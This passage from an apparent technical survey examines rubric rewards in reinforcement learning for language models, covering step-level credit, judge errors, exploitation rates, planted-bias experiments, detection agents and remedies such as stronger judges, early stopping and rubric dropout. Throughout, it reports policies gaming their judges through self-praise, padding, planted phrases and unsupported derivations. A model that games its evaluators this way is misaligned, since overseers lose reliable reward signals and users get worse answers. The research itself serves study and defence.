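| No reinforcement learning | 38.6 | 52.5 | 41.0 | 54.2 |
| Outcome only | 41.0 | 56.5 | 46.0 | 57.4 |
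| Outcome plus one process score per rollout | 41.5 | 56.8 | 43.8 | 57.1 |
| Outcome plus a process score per step | 47.8 | 61.2 | 47.1 | 59.5 |

Without fine-tuning, a single process score added almost nothing to the outcome reward, while step scores added 6.8 and 4.7 points. The abstract gives the average of these two gains, 5.8. The introduction gives 10.8, which the results don't support. After fine-tuning, the advantage of step scores over the outcome reward shrank to 1.1 and 2.1 points, because a policy that has already imitated good traces has less to learn from the process criteria.

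The policies also met more of the criteria, by about 15.5 points on average. This is weaker evidence because training rewarded them for meeting the criteria. Even so, the 4B model satisfied only 19.1% of the criteria on assessing its overall reasoning.

Both papers support the conclusion that process criteria are more useful when credit goes to particular steps. However, scoring individual steps doesn't always help. SRaR also tested GRPO-VPS, which scores each step by the probability the policy assigns to the correct answer after that step. It reached 61.68 on the 8B model and 61.40 on the 32B model, well below DAPO and, on the larger model, no better than ordinary GRPO.

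### Whether a separate rubric term prevents gaming

SRaR normalises the outcome reward and the rubric credits separately before adding them. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* claims that, as a result, no rollout can inflate its overall advantage by gaming the rubric. This doesn't follow, because the overall advantage still includes the rubric credit.

If rollout C from the earlier table mentions a derivation without carrying it out, and the judge wrongly accepts this as meeting another SUGGEST criterion, C's credit for step 2 rises from 0.2 to 0.4. The normalised credits become 0.71 for A, −1.41 for B and 0.71 for C. The false credit raises C's total advantage from −1.07 to −0.71 and lowers A's from 1.73 to 1.41, although A did nothing differently.

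Separation does protect the outcome term, whose mean and standard deviation no longer depend on the judge. Normalisation also limits the damage at any one step, since a normalised credit can't exceed 2.65 with the eight rollouts per prompt used here. But the outcome term has the same limit and the same typical size, so the rubric can still reverse it. When every rollout gets the answer right in the correct format, the outcome term is zero and the advantage depends entirely on the rubric, unless the trainer discards such groups, as DAPO normally does. FaithMed multiplies its process advantage by 0.05, so a policy gains much less by fooling its judge.

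The experiments suggest that separating the outcome and rubric scores makes little difference to accuracy either. Merging them into one number before assigning it to the steps with rubric credit gave an average accuracy of 72.06. That is only 0.47 points below the full method and 3.10 above response-level scoring, so most of the benefit evidently comes from which steps receive credit.

### Criteria from successful solutions

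GPT-5 writes the rubrics for SRaR, so they can only be as good as GPT-5 can make them. *AutoRubric* doesn't use a stronger model. The policy attempts each problem several times, the method keeps the attempts with right answers, and a language model lists the steps that recur in them, which become the criteria, or checkpoints. A step that appears in most of the correct attempts is probably part of the solution, and one that appears in only a single attempt is probably unnecessary.

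This produced rubrics for 26,144 of 38,870 training problems, with about 3.5 checkpoints each. The remaining third presumably includes many problems that the policy rarely or never solved, so the method helps least with the hardest problems, where help would be most useful. A step can also recur without being valid. If a policy usually simplified 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the 6s, that step would recur in its right answers and could become a checkpoint.

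*AutoRubric* combines the share of checkpoints that a response meets with the outcome reward. Although the checkpoints describe single steps, every token in the response gets the same credit. The training problems include images, but the judge receives only text. Judging this way takes less compute, and the judge can do without the images because the checkpoints already state what a solution should have read from them.

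*Genesis* (2026) also works with images and merges its step judgements. It creates training images by editing photographs and writes a reference chain of reasoning for each one. The judge checks whether each step in a response matches the corresponding reference step, and rates logical validity and consistency. A weighted sum then gives one reward per response, so a mistake in step 3 also lowers the advantage of step 1.

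*Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* found little benefit from process criteria. With ordinary GRPO on a 7-billion-parameter model, rubrics with only factual criteria gave an average score of 53.5, and adding process criteria raised it to 53.7. With the full method, adding them raised the score from 55.2 to 55.8. The small gains may be due to the design rather than the criteria, since process criteria have no effect on a response that meets every factual criterion, and the factual criteria already include intermediate results.

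The larger gain came from using failed criteria as instructions. When none of the first seven rollouts meets every criterion, the policy receives the best one and the criteria that rollout failed, then writes an improved version, which becomes the eighth rollout. The full method scored 2.1 points higher than rubric rewards alone. The failed criteria identify what is missing, which is more specific than a lower advantage for the step where it should have been.

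### Expert criteria for one action

A developer can sometimes avoid dividing credit among an agent's steps by training only one of them. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, do this at the investment company Vanguard. Their agent rewrites a user's question as a search query, retrieves documents and composes an answer. They train only the rewriting model and keep the search system and the answering model fixed, so any change in the retrieved documents comes from the query.

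Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades. The researchers turned these explanations into four weighted criteria, which cover whether the rewrite keeps the user's intent, keeps important names and numbers, is specific enough, and is well formed. A judge scores each rewrite from 0 to 2 on each criterion. Before training, the researchers check that the judge ranks rewrites as the experts did. The judge can then score any number of rewrites without further expert grading.

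The final reward combines the rubric with an automatic measure of how many useful passages the query retrieves and how high they rank. With this reward, 44% of groups had rollouts with different scores, compared with 6.5% under a pass-or-fail reward, so the policy could learn from many more groups. Retrieval improved by up to 6% on one measure and 6.7% on another. However, the experiment doesn't isolate the experts' contribution, because the automatic measure also gives partial credit. It also used Natural Questions, a public set of general-knowledge questions with known answers, so it doesn't show how well the method works in the fields it is meant for, such as finance, where only an expert can judge a query.

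### Right answers without a derivation

A rubric can also target the steps that let a policy reach a right answer by invalid reasoning. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes six kinds of fault in such solutions from a 4-billion-parameter model trained on outcomes alone. One is a "numerical coincidence", such as cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4. Other solutions generalised from a few cases, made convenient assumptions, ignored conditions such as not dividing by zero, or contained mistakes that happened not to affect the answer. In a "Miracle Step", the solution jumps to the correct result with no valid derivation.

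Memorisation may explain many of the jumps. When the researchers made the model answer without any working and collected its 64 most likely answers, the correct one was among them for 83% of the problems with Miracle Steps and 63% of those with the other faults. The researchers don't claim this proves memorisation is the cause, but guessing is unlikely because many of the answers are formulas or numbers up to 999.

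Mang and colleagues' remedy is a trained judge, the Rubric Reward Model. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a rubric for each problem and scores sample solutions from 0 to 10, and a 4-billion-parameter model learns to reproduce those scores, giving one score to each whole solution. At detecting unsound right answers, it reached an F1 of 0.69, compared with 0.55 for a similar-sized model that had only a list of the six faults and 0.38 for an existing reward model that scores steps. So a step-level judge can be worse at finding bad reasoning than a response-level judge with a problem-specific rubric. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the difference may come from Gemini's help rather than the rubrics. Of the solutions that their judge gave full marks, 17.6% were unsound.

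The researchers then trained one policy with this score as its reward and another with an exact answer check. On AIME 2024, they counted a problem as solved if at least one of 1,024 attempts had both a right answer and sound reasoning. The policy trained with the answer check solved 26.7% of the problems, and the one trained with the rubric reward solved 62.6%. This test is generous because a single success is enough, so it measures what a policy can occasionally do more than how well it does on a typical attempt.

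The kinds of fault also changed:

| Fault in a right-answer solution | Trained on outcomes | Trained on rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Miracle Step | 175 | 50 |
| Conditions ignored | 232 | 113 |
| Unverified assumption | 213 | 167 |
| Mistake that doesn't affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

Gemini made these classifications too, but people checked its decisions and found no bias towards the rubric-trained policy. Mang and colleagues attribute the increase in the last row to longer derivations, where small slips are more likely. A single score for the whole solution doesn't identify the line containing the slip. Step-level credit should help with this, but Mang and colleagues didn't test it.

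These results don't show whether the model uses the new derivations to reach its answers. If a policy can already recall an answer, a rubric reward will encourage it to write a convincing derivation even when the answer doesn't depend on that derivation. Rewarding the text of a model's reasoning can also make it a less faithful record of how the model reached its answer, because training favours whatever satisfies the judge. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that its automated graders do not see the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before its response) during reinforcement learning.

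A developer can follow that practice and still reward steps that are part of the response. SRaR uses Qwen3 in its non-thinking mode, so the numbered steps that the judge reads are the solution itself. FaithMed's judge instead reads the reasoning that the policy writes before each search or answer.

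## When training exploits the judge's errors

The agreement figures for GPT-4o-mini and the other judges came from responses by a policy that had not yet trained on rubric rewards. Training changes the policy's responses, so the judge's accuracy can change even though the judge stays the same.

Suppose a judge wrongly accepts every vague answer to the insulin question and grades all other answers correctly. If 4% of the untrained policy's answers are vague, the judge is right 96% of the time. Once training on this judge's verdicts has made 70% of the answers vague, the same judge is right only 30% of the time. This is reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises while the policy's answers move away from what the reward was meant to measure.

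Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured a change of this kind on grade-school mathematics, using small models. The judge was given a problem and a proposed solution, but no rubric or reference answer. Before training, the judge Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct accepted 27% of the wrong solutions from a 0.5-billion-parameter policy. After 100 to 150 steps of training against this judge, it accepted 86%. On held-out problems, it accepted 57% of the policy's answers before training and 91% afterwards, while the policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. The wrong solutions were often fluent. One that a larger judge accepted was correct until the last line, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41.

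A policy exploits only some of a judge's errors. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) argue in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* that this depends on how often the policy produces a flaw multiplied by how often the judge accepts it. A judge may accept a lone bracket as a correct answer, but this is harmless if the policy never writes one. In their mathematics experiments, this product was a better predictor than the judge's error rate alone of which flaw a policy would exploit first.

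Policies also exploited the more accurate of two judges more often. That judge was better at grading ordinary answers but more likely to accept certain meaningless ones. Exploitation occurred only on hard prompts, where a wrongly accepted response is often the only one in its group to earn a reward and so gets a large advantage. These policies almost never produced the flaws naturally, so the researchers first fine-tuned them to produce them occasionally.

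### The exploitation rate

When the training judge's reward rises, the policy may be writing better responses, exploiting the judge, or both. Mahmoud and colleagues separate the two by looking at criteria that the judge has only just started to credit. Every 25 training steps, they find the criteria that the training judge marks as met now but did not mark as met at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the share of these, by weight, that every member of the reference panel rejects:

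$$E = \frac{\sum_{c \in \text{new}} w_c\, u_c}{\sum_{c \in \text{new}} w_c}$$

Both sums run over the newly credited criteria for all test prompts. The weight of criterion $c$ is $w_c$, and $u_c$ is 1 if all three panel members reject it and 0 otherwise.

An invented rubric for the insulin question shows the calculation:

| Criterion | Weight | Training judge, step 100 | Training judge, step 125 | Panel members who accept it at step 125 |
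|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says to refrigerate unopened insulin | 3 | met | met | 3 |
| Says never to freeze insulin | 2 | not met | met | 3 |
| States that opened insulin lasts about 28 days | 3 | not met | met | 0 |
| Explains that heat makes insulin less effective | 1 | not met | met | 1 |
| Advises checking the expiry date | 1 | not met | not met | 0 |

The training judge newly credits three criteria, with a total weight of 6. The whole panel rejects only the one about 28 days, which has a weight of 3, so the exploitation rate is 3/6, or 50%. If rejection by a majority were enough, the criterion about heat would count too, and the rate would be 67%.

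Mahmoud and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because they require all three members to reject a criterion. This is reasonable, but the true rates could still be lower, because all three could wrongly reject a criterion that the response meets.

The rate covers only new credits, so a false credit counts once, no matter how long the policy keeps earning it. The rate can also rise even if the number of false credits doesn't, when the policy runs out of genuine improvements.

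### A weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct four times, once for each combination of domain (medicine or science) and judge (GPT-4o-mini as the weak judge or GPT-OSS-120B as the strong judge). Each run made five passes through its domain's training prompts, 12,519 in medicine and 19,806 in science. The researchers measured the exploitation rate on 300 test prompts in each domain.

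| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge, most of the newly credited weight went to criteria that the whole panel rejected. Larger policies didn't help. In medicine, policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, although the panel scored their responses higher overall.

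The policy still improved when trained with the weak judge. In medicine, its reward from the panel rose from 0.246 to 0.379 at step 250, then slipped to 0.360 by step 450. In science, it rose from 0.302 to 0.357 and ended at 0.353. The second half of training was therefore mostly wasted, though it undid little of the earlier progress. But the weak judge's reward kept rising until the end or close to it, so a developer who watched only that number would have had no reason to stop.

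HealthBench, graded by GPT-4.1, provides a separate check on the medical runs. The policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this as losing 25% of the gain, but the loss is about 19% by their figures. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and was at 0.316 at step 450.

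Each configuration had only one training run, so the exact rates and the timing of the peaks could change with another random seed. The difference between the judges is large and appears in both domains, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

The panel is a more serious limitation, because its models may share errors with one another and with the training judge. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that combining judges into a jury does not remove a doubt they all share. GPT-OSS-120B's exploitation rate may therefore be low partly because it shares errors with the panel. A low rate also shows only that the judge applied the rubric as the panel would, and the rubric may leave out something important.

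### Planting a known bias

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly when hacking begins or which of the judge's biases caused it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made both measurable by planting a known bias. Their training environment is called CHERRL. One judge scores each response against the rubric, and a second checks for a planted feature, such as self-praise. The training reward is

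$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + \alpha\, b$$

where $J_{\text{unbiased}}$ is the rubric score, $b$ is 1 if the response has the feature and 0 if not, and $\alpha$ is the size of the bonus, usually 0.5. A response that scores 0.6 on the rubric and praises itself earns 1.1, which beats a perfect response without self-praise. The researchers log the two parts separately, so they can see which one is driving the reward up.

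They trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a dataset for following instructions. In each run, they planted one of four biases, which rewarded specific words, blessing phrases, self-praise or a rigid output format. The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight settings:

| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Start of hacking (step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Specific words | 116 | 1.09 |
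| VerInstruct | Rigid format | 301 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Specific words | 91 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |

The researchers define the start of hacking as the step at which two signals have both passed a threshold. The first signal is the average gap between the training reward and the rubric score. With a bonus of 0.5, a gap of 0.10 means that a fifth of responses earn the bonus. The second is the share of high-scoring responses that contain the feature. The researchers tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common starting step.

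Exploiting a bias made the policies worse at the intended task. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, the untrained model scored 31.7. Training on VerInstruct without a planted bias raised the score to 33.3, while the policies that learned to exploit a bias scored 23.7 to 27.3. On HealthBench, training without a planted bias raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4. The policy that learned self-praise fell to 36.1, but the other two that exploited a bias kept some of the benefit of training, scoring 43.2 and 44.4.

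The odds ratio in the table measures how strongly a feature is associated with successful responses, using only the first 60 steps. If 20% of successful responses and 10% of unsuccessful ones contain the feature, the ratio is (0.2/0.8) / (0.1/0.9), or 2.25. A ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in successful responses. Wang and colleagues suggest that training for success then makes the feature more common as a side effect, so the policy encounters the bonus sooner. Within each dataset, hacking did start earlier for features with higher ratios.

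They also claim that this relationship holds for other bonus sizes, but their figures don't support the claim well. With a bonus of 0.3, the format feature on VerInstruct had a ratio of 0.88 and hacking started at step 316. Specific words on HealthBench had a lower ratio, 0.79, yet hacking started at step 133. The order also contradicted the claim with a bonus of 1.0. Comparing different datasets may be unfair, but without such comparisons the evidence is three runs per dataset.

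A simpler explanation for some of the differences is that a policy takes longer to discover a feature it rarely produces, which would fit the findings of Lyu and colleagues. The odds ratio doesn't measure how common a feature is. Wang and colleagues themselves suggest that rarity explains why the policy never exploited blessing phrases on VerInstruct or the rigid format on HealthBench.

Once a policy has found a bias, how fast it exploits that bias seems to depend on how easily it can produce the feature the bias rewards. When asked directly for each feature, Qwen3-4B produced three of them at least 95% of the time, but the rigid format only 66% of the time. In training on VerInstruct, the format took about 140 steps to spread from 20% to 30% of responses, whatever the size of the bonus. On HealthBench, the specific words spread from 20% to 60% in fewer than 30 steps.

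The planted biases are simpler than most real ones. Each run had only one bias, which gave the same bonus on every prompt. A judge that passes a response meeting only half of a compound criterion makes a less obvious error, which may be harder for a policy to exploit and for a researcher to notice.

### Finding the start of hacking in training logs

CHERRL provides a reference point for when hacking begins, so researchers can also use it to test methods of detecting hacking. Wang and colleagues built an agent that reads the step number, prompt, response, total score and rubric from the training log, but has no access to the two parts of the reward. The agent compares early and late responses, guesses what shortcut the policy has learned, counts how often the shortcut occurs at different steps, and narrows down when it began to spread.

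With Qwen3.5-plus, the agent's estimates were off by an average of 20 steps across the six runs. Most of the error came from the format run on VerInstruct, where the feature spread so gradually that different thresholds put the start anywhere from step 301 to step 443. Claude Code, a general coding agent, was off by an average of 33 steps with the same model and 46 steps with Claude Opus. A simpler monitor, which judged samples from 16 checkpoints separately, raised no alarm in three of the six runs. The specialised agent cost about $0.05 per log, compared with $1.56 for Claude Code with Opus.

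All six logs contained hacking, so the test didn't measure the agent's false-alarm rate. Including the two runs without hacking would have been a natural check. The agent also had the complete log, including late responses in which the shortcut was obvious. Detecting hacking during training would be harder, because the agent could not compare current responses with later ones. For now, the evidence supports using the agent to audit a finished run rather than to give an early warning.

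### Using a stronger judge

The most direct remedy is a judge that makes fewer false positives, which leaves the policy less to exploit. The best evidence for this with rubrics comes from Mahmoud and colleagues, who found that changing only the judge kept the exploitation rate low and stable, though it never reached zero.

Wang's mathematics experiments also support using a stronger judge, although they didn't use rubrics. With Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as the judge, the share of wrong solutions it accepted rose from 45% to 99%, and the small policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 9%. With the 7-billion-parameter version, the share rose from 16% to 47% and accuracy stayed at 33%. The larger judge prevented the decline, but the policy didn't improve. The judge may not be the reason, because training this policy on known answers brought no detectable improvement either.

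A judge's size alone is a poor guide when choosing between model families. Against the same policy, OLMo-2-7B ended up accepting 89% of wrong solutions, almost twice as many as the Qwen judge of similar size. Overall accuracy can also mislead, so a developer should test a judge on the flaws the policy is likely to produce.

An imperfect judge can be good enough to train against. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a policy against several flawed judges while an exact checker scored every rollout. The policy exploited a judge's leniency only when that leniency applied to behaviour the policy could produce. Training against a language-model judge raised the exact score from 0.73 to about 0.87, roughly as much as training against the exact checker.

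The main drawback of a stronger judge is its cost, because it has to grade every rollout. Mahmoud and colleagues describe GPT-OSS-120B as substantially more expensive to run than GPT-4o-mini. Yang and colleagues use Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a stronger judge. It costs at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, so they can afford it for periodic checks but not for training.

### Stopping at the right time

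If a policy improves at first and then begins to exploit the judge, a developer can stop training near the peak. Finding the peak with the reference panel requires verdicts from three expensive models at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues propose instead using the self-internalization gap, a signal that uses only the policy's own probabilities.

At each checkpoint, the policy receives a prompt together with its rubric and writes 10 responses. The method then measures how probable the policy finds those same responses with the rubric in view and with the prompt alone. For each response, it takes the average log-probability per token in both situations and subtracts:

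$$\Delta = \text{mean}\left(\ell^{\text{prompt}} - \ell^{\text{cond}}\right)$$

Here $\ell^{\text{prompt}}$ is the average log-probability without the rubric, $\ell^{\text{cond}}$ is the average with it, and the mean is over all responses to 300 evaluation prompts. For example, if the averages are −1.3 without the rubric and −0.9 with it, the gap is −0.4. If training raises the first to −1.0 and leaves the second unchanged, the gap becomes −0.1. A gap close to zero means the policy has learned to write much as it would if given the rubric.

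This is useful only if the responses written with the rubric in view are good. When the model was trained on medicine with the weak judge, the panel scored these responses between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout. Even the untrained model scored 0.75 when it could see the rubric, about twice the best score the trained policy reached without it. The gap therefore measures the policy against a high and fairly stable standard.

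In all four main runs, the gap followed the panel's reward closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. Any two measures that both rise early in training will correlate strongly, so the timing of the peaks is better evidence. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of when the panel's reward peaked. With the weak judge, the gap stopped improving midway through training, but the training reward did not show this.

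The benefit of stopping at the right time was modest. Mahmoud and colleagues compared ways of choosing a checkpoint for policies of three sizes, in medicine with the weak judge. Checkpoints chosen by the gap scored at most 0.13 points below the best checkpoint on panel reward, while those chosen by training reward scored 0.45 to 1.81 points below it.

The method needs no judge, but the policy has to write and score 3,000 responses at each checkpoint. A developer also has to train past the peak to recognise it, and keep earlier checkpoints to go back to. If the rubric rewards the wrong things, responses written with the rubric in view will have the same faults, and the developer will not be able to detect them from the gap.

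### Scoring a random subset of criteria

Yang and colleagues' method, Rubric Dropout, tries to make the reward harder to exploit in the first place. A policy may learn that a tidy bulleted summary always satisfies "well organised", whatever the summary contains. If the reward includes that criterion at every step, training reinforces the trick every time. Rubric Dropout removes a random fraction of the criteria at each step, usually 30% or 50%, but always keeps at least three. The reward becomes

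$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

where $s_k$ is the verdict on criterion $k$, $w_k$ is its weight, and $m_k$ is 1 if the method keeps the criterion and 0 if it drops it. Every rollout for a prompt gets the same selection, because GRPO could not fairly compare rollouts that faced different criteria. The judge still grades the whole rubric in one call, so the method adds no judging cost and developers can keep logging the full score.

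On average, dropout doesn't change which rollout leads. Suppose one rollout in a group of four meets a criterion with weight 3 that the others miss. Before normalisation, its weighted score is 2.25 above the group's average. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, this lead is 2.25 half the time and zero otherwise. A rollout that has the same lead because it alone meets three criteria with weight 1 loses the whole lead only when all three are dropped, which happens 12.5% of the time. The average lead is 1.125 in both cases, but it varies more when it comes from one criterion. Yang and colleagues suggest that this extra noise slows the learning of narrow tricks more than general improvement, though they present this as intuition rather than an established mechanism.

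The researchers trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the model's responses to prompts from outside the training set, using HealthBench-Hard for medicine and ResearchQA for science. Without dropout, Claude's score for the 8-billion-parameter model's medical responses peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same responses kept rising, to 72%. On science, every response late in training hit the length limit, and most of the text was repeated headers and placeholder lists.

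The table gives Claude's average scores late in training, from step 400 to step 600.

| Model | Medicine, no dropout | Medicine, 30% | Medicine, 50% | Science, no dropout | Science, 30% | Science, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The science results are fairly convincing, especially for the largest model, where both dropout rates added more than 6 points. The medical gains are small enough that they could be due to chance. Nearly every figure comes from one training run, but the researchers ran 50% dropout twice on the 4-billion-parameter model in medicine. One run scored 26.2, the figure in the table, and the other scored 23.1, about the same as without dropout.

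This also affects the comparison with Block Dropout, the version that drops similar criteria together. The reported gain of 2.8 points in this setting comes from comparing a block run with the weaker ordinary run. In the other pair of runs, ordinary dropout scored higher, at 26.2 to 25.1. Block Dropout did better in the other five settings, by 0.8 to 2.2 points, but each of those comparisons uses one run of each kind.

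Too much dropout removes the benefit. On medical prompts with the largest model, dropping 60% of the criteria gave a score of 27.7%, slightly lower than without dropout. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the remaining criteria no longer covering every aspect of quality.

Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. On science, the largest model's score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with 50% dropout. At step 600 in medicine, GPT-4o-mini still gave credit where Claude did not on 37.9% of all criteria, down from 41.5%.

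Early stopping would have helped more in these runs. Without dropout, the largest model reached 67.5% on science at its peak, about 10 points above the late average with 50% dropout. Dropout is therefore most useful when a developer can't tell where the peak is or needs to keep training past it. The two remedies could work together, but neither paper tests the combination.

All three remedies leave the rubric as written. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faults in the rubric before training, and presents this as a complement to methods such as Rubric Dropout.

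## What the rubric leaves out

Even a perfect judge checks only the criteria it is given. In the insulin rubric used to explain the exploitation rate, the five criteria have a total weight of 10. Suppose one answer correctly covers refrigeration, freezing and the 28 days, and scores 0.8. A longer answer scores 1.0 by meeting all five criteria, but it also says that cloudy insulin has always gone bad, which is false because some types are normally cloudy. Every verdict is correct, but the answer with the false claim gets the higher reward because no criterion covers how insulin looks. The exploitation rate would not reveal this, since the reference panel applies the same rubric.

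### The same answers with and without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this kind of failure in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after medical training with the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. The three panel models compared the trained model's answers with the untrained model's, first by applying the rubric and then by making an overall judgement without it. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but the untrained model on 78.4% without it. Of the 432 prompts on which neither method gave a tie, the panel favoured the trained model with the rubric and the untrained model without it on 304 (70%).

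For the comparison without the rubric, each judge saw the two answers in both orders, rated them from 1 to 7 on five dimensions, and then gave an overall rating.

| Dimension | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
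| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The trained model improved only on completeness. Conciseness fell, which is unsurprising because the model's answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

Training with a stronger judge reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. (The 0.95 differs from the table's 1.02, probably because the comparison across runs used only GPT-5.4.) In science, it fell by 1.65 with the weak judge and by 0.31 with the strong one. Even in the best of the four runs, science with the strong judge, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons made without a rubric.

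### Why presence outweighs absence

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is the balance of the criteria. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Presence criteria, which reward an answer for containing something, had 90.2% of the weight. Absence criteria, which require the answer to be free of errors or unwanted content, had 8.6%, and the rest fitted neither group.

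| What the criterion checks | Group | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | Presence | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list of items | Presence | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style and clarity | Presence | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer | Presence | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | Presence | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| That something does not appear | Absence | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
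| That the answer has no errors | Absence | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

A rubric's author can list the facts an answer should contain, but not every way it could be wrong, padded or misleading. The share of presence criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gains were on disclaimers and topic mentions, which a policy can add to almost any answer. Specific statements, which require knowledge, improved much less.

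The evidence for this explanation is correlational. The researchers followed the same prompts across eight checkpoints and subtracted each prompt's average so that hard prompts wouldn't distort the result. Answers that met more presence criteria also tended to be longer (correlation 0.53) and to contain more claims (0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20). Meeting absence criteria had no such relationship with length or the number of claims. But any two quantities that rise during training will correlate in this kind of analysis. A direct test would be to train a second policy on rubrics that give more weight to absence criteria, which Mahmoud and colleagues leave for future work.

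HealthBench offers a partial comparison because its rubrics are more balanced, with 76.1% of the weight on presence and 22.5% on absence. Excluding ties, judging with and without the rubric favoured the same model 58.5% of the time on HealthBench prompts, compared with 27.8% on the original prompts. The higher agreement fits the explanation, but the trained model also wrote shorter answers to HealthBench prompts, about 3,400 characters on average, which could account for some of the difference.

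### Whether the judges without a rubric are right

Judges without a rubric have biases of their own, so the second set of judgements may be no more trustworthy than the first. But their best-known bias, a preference for longer answers, can't explain the result, because it would have helped the trained model here.

The instructions are a more serious concern. They name five dimensions, two of which, conciseness and relevance, penalise padding. They also tell the judge to score an answer that lists many items and gets several wrong below a shorter, accurate one. The instructions are therefore a short general rubric that warns against the fault the researchers suspected.

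The scale for factual correctness also depends on the number of errors. One or two minor errors give a 5, and five or more give a 1. An answer with two false claims out of 10 would therefore get a 5, while an answer with six out of 30 would get a 1, although the share of false claims is the same. In the correlational analysis, the number of presence criteria met had almost no correlation with the share of claims that were wrong (−0.01). The trained model may make more claims at about the same error rate. The scale is still defensible, because a patient who reads six false claims is worse off than one who reads two.

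The experiment shows that the same answers rate very differently under two reasonable standards, and it gives good reason to doubt the one the policy was trained on. But no doctors or patients compared the answers, so it doesn't establish how much worse the trained model is for the people who would use it.

The disagreement also affects how to read other results. Much of the evidence that rubric rewards work consists of higher HealthBench scores, and HealthBench puts about three quarters of its weight on presence. On HealthBench prompts, the trained model's score rose from 0.212 to 0.308, while its overall rating without a rubric fell slightly, from 4.64 to 4.41. A policy can evidently score much higher on this benchmark without giving answers that the same judges rate better overall.

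### Adding criteria about faults

The obvious remedy is to add criteria about what an answer should avoid, or to give existing ones more weight. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) uses both approaches as comparison methods. One method adds the same two criteria to every rubric, requiring that every part of the answer be necessary, with no repetition or padding, and that every claim be correct and supported. The other has a language model increase the weights of the rubric's existing criteria about what to avoid.

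Like the fixed list that Gunjal and colleagues tried, these general criteria require a judge that knows the subject. The necessity criterion also combines several requirements, and a long answer will nearly always contain something unnecessary, so every rollout in a group may fail it. Graded verdicts would help with this last problem.

A criterion against false claims also needs enough weight to change the ranking. Suppose the insulin rubric gains one with weight $w$. The short, accurate answer then scores $(8+w)/(10+w)$ and the longer one with the false claim scores $10/(10+w)$, so the accurate answer scores higher only if $w$ is above 2. Absence criteria make up 8.6% of the total weight on average in Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics. At that share, $w$ would be about 0.94, and the accurate answer would still score lower, at 0.82 against 0.91.

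Developers can also change how the criteria combine. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that in a weighted sum, a response can make up for missing a critical criterion by satisfying easier ones. It describes an alternative called conjunctive grouping, which gives credit for a group of criteria only if the response meets all of them. If the 28-day criterion and the one against false claims formed a group, the longer insulin answer would lose the credit for both and score 0.64. But grouping can only strengthen criteria already in the rubric.

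Specific negative criteria, such as Pitfalls, are easier to judge but harder to think of. Removing Pitfalls made no difference in the experiment, but this result may understate their value. The experiment used HealthBench for testing, which focuses on what a response includes, so any benefit from Pitfalls would be harder to detect.

### Changing the criteria during training

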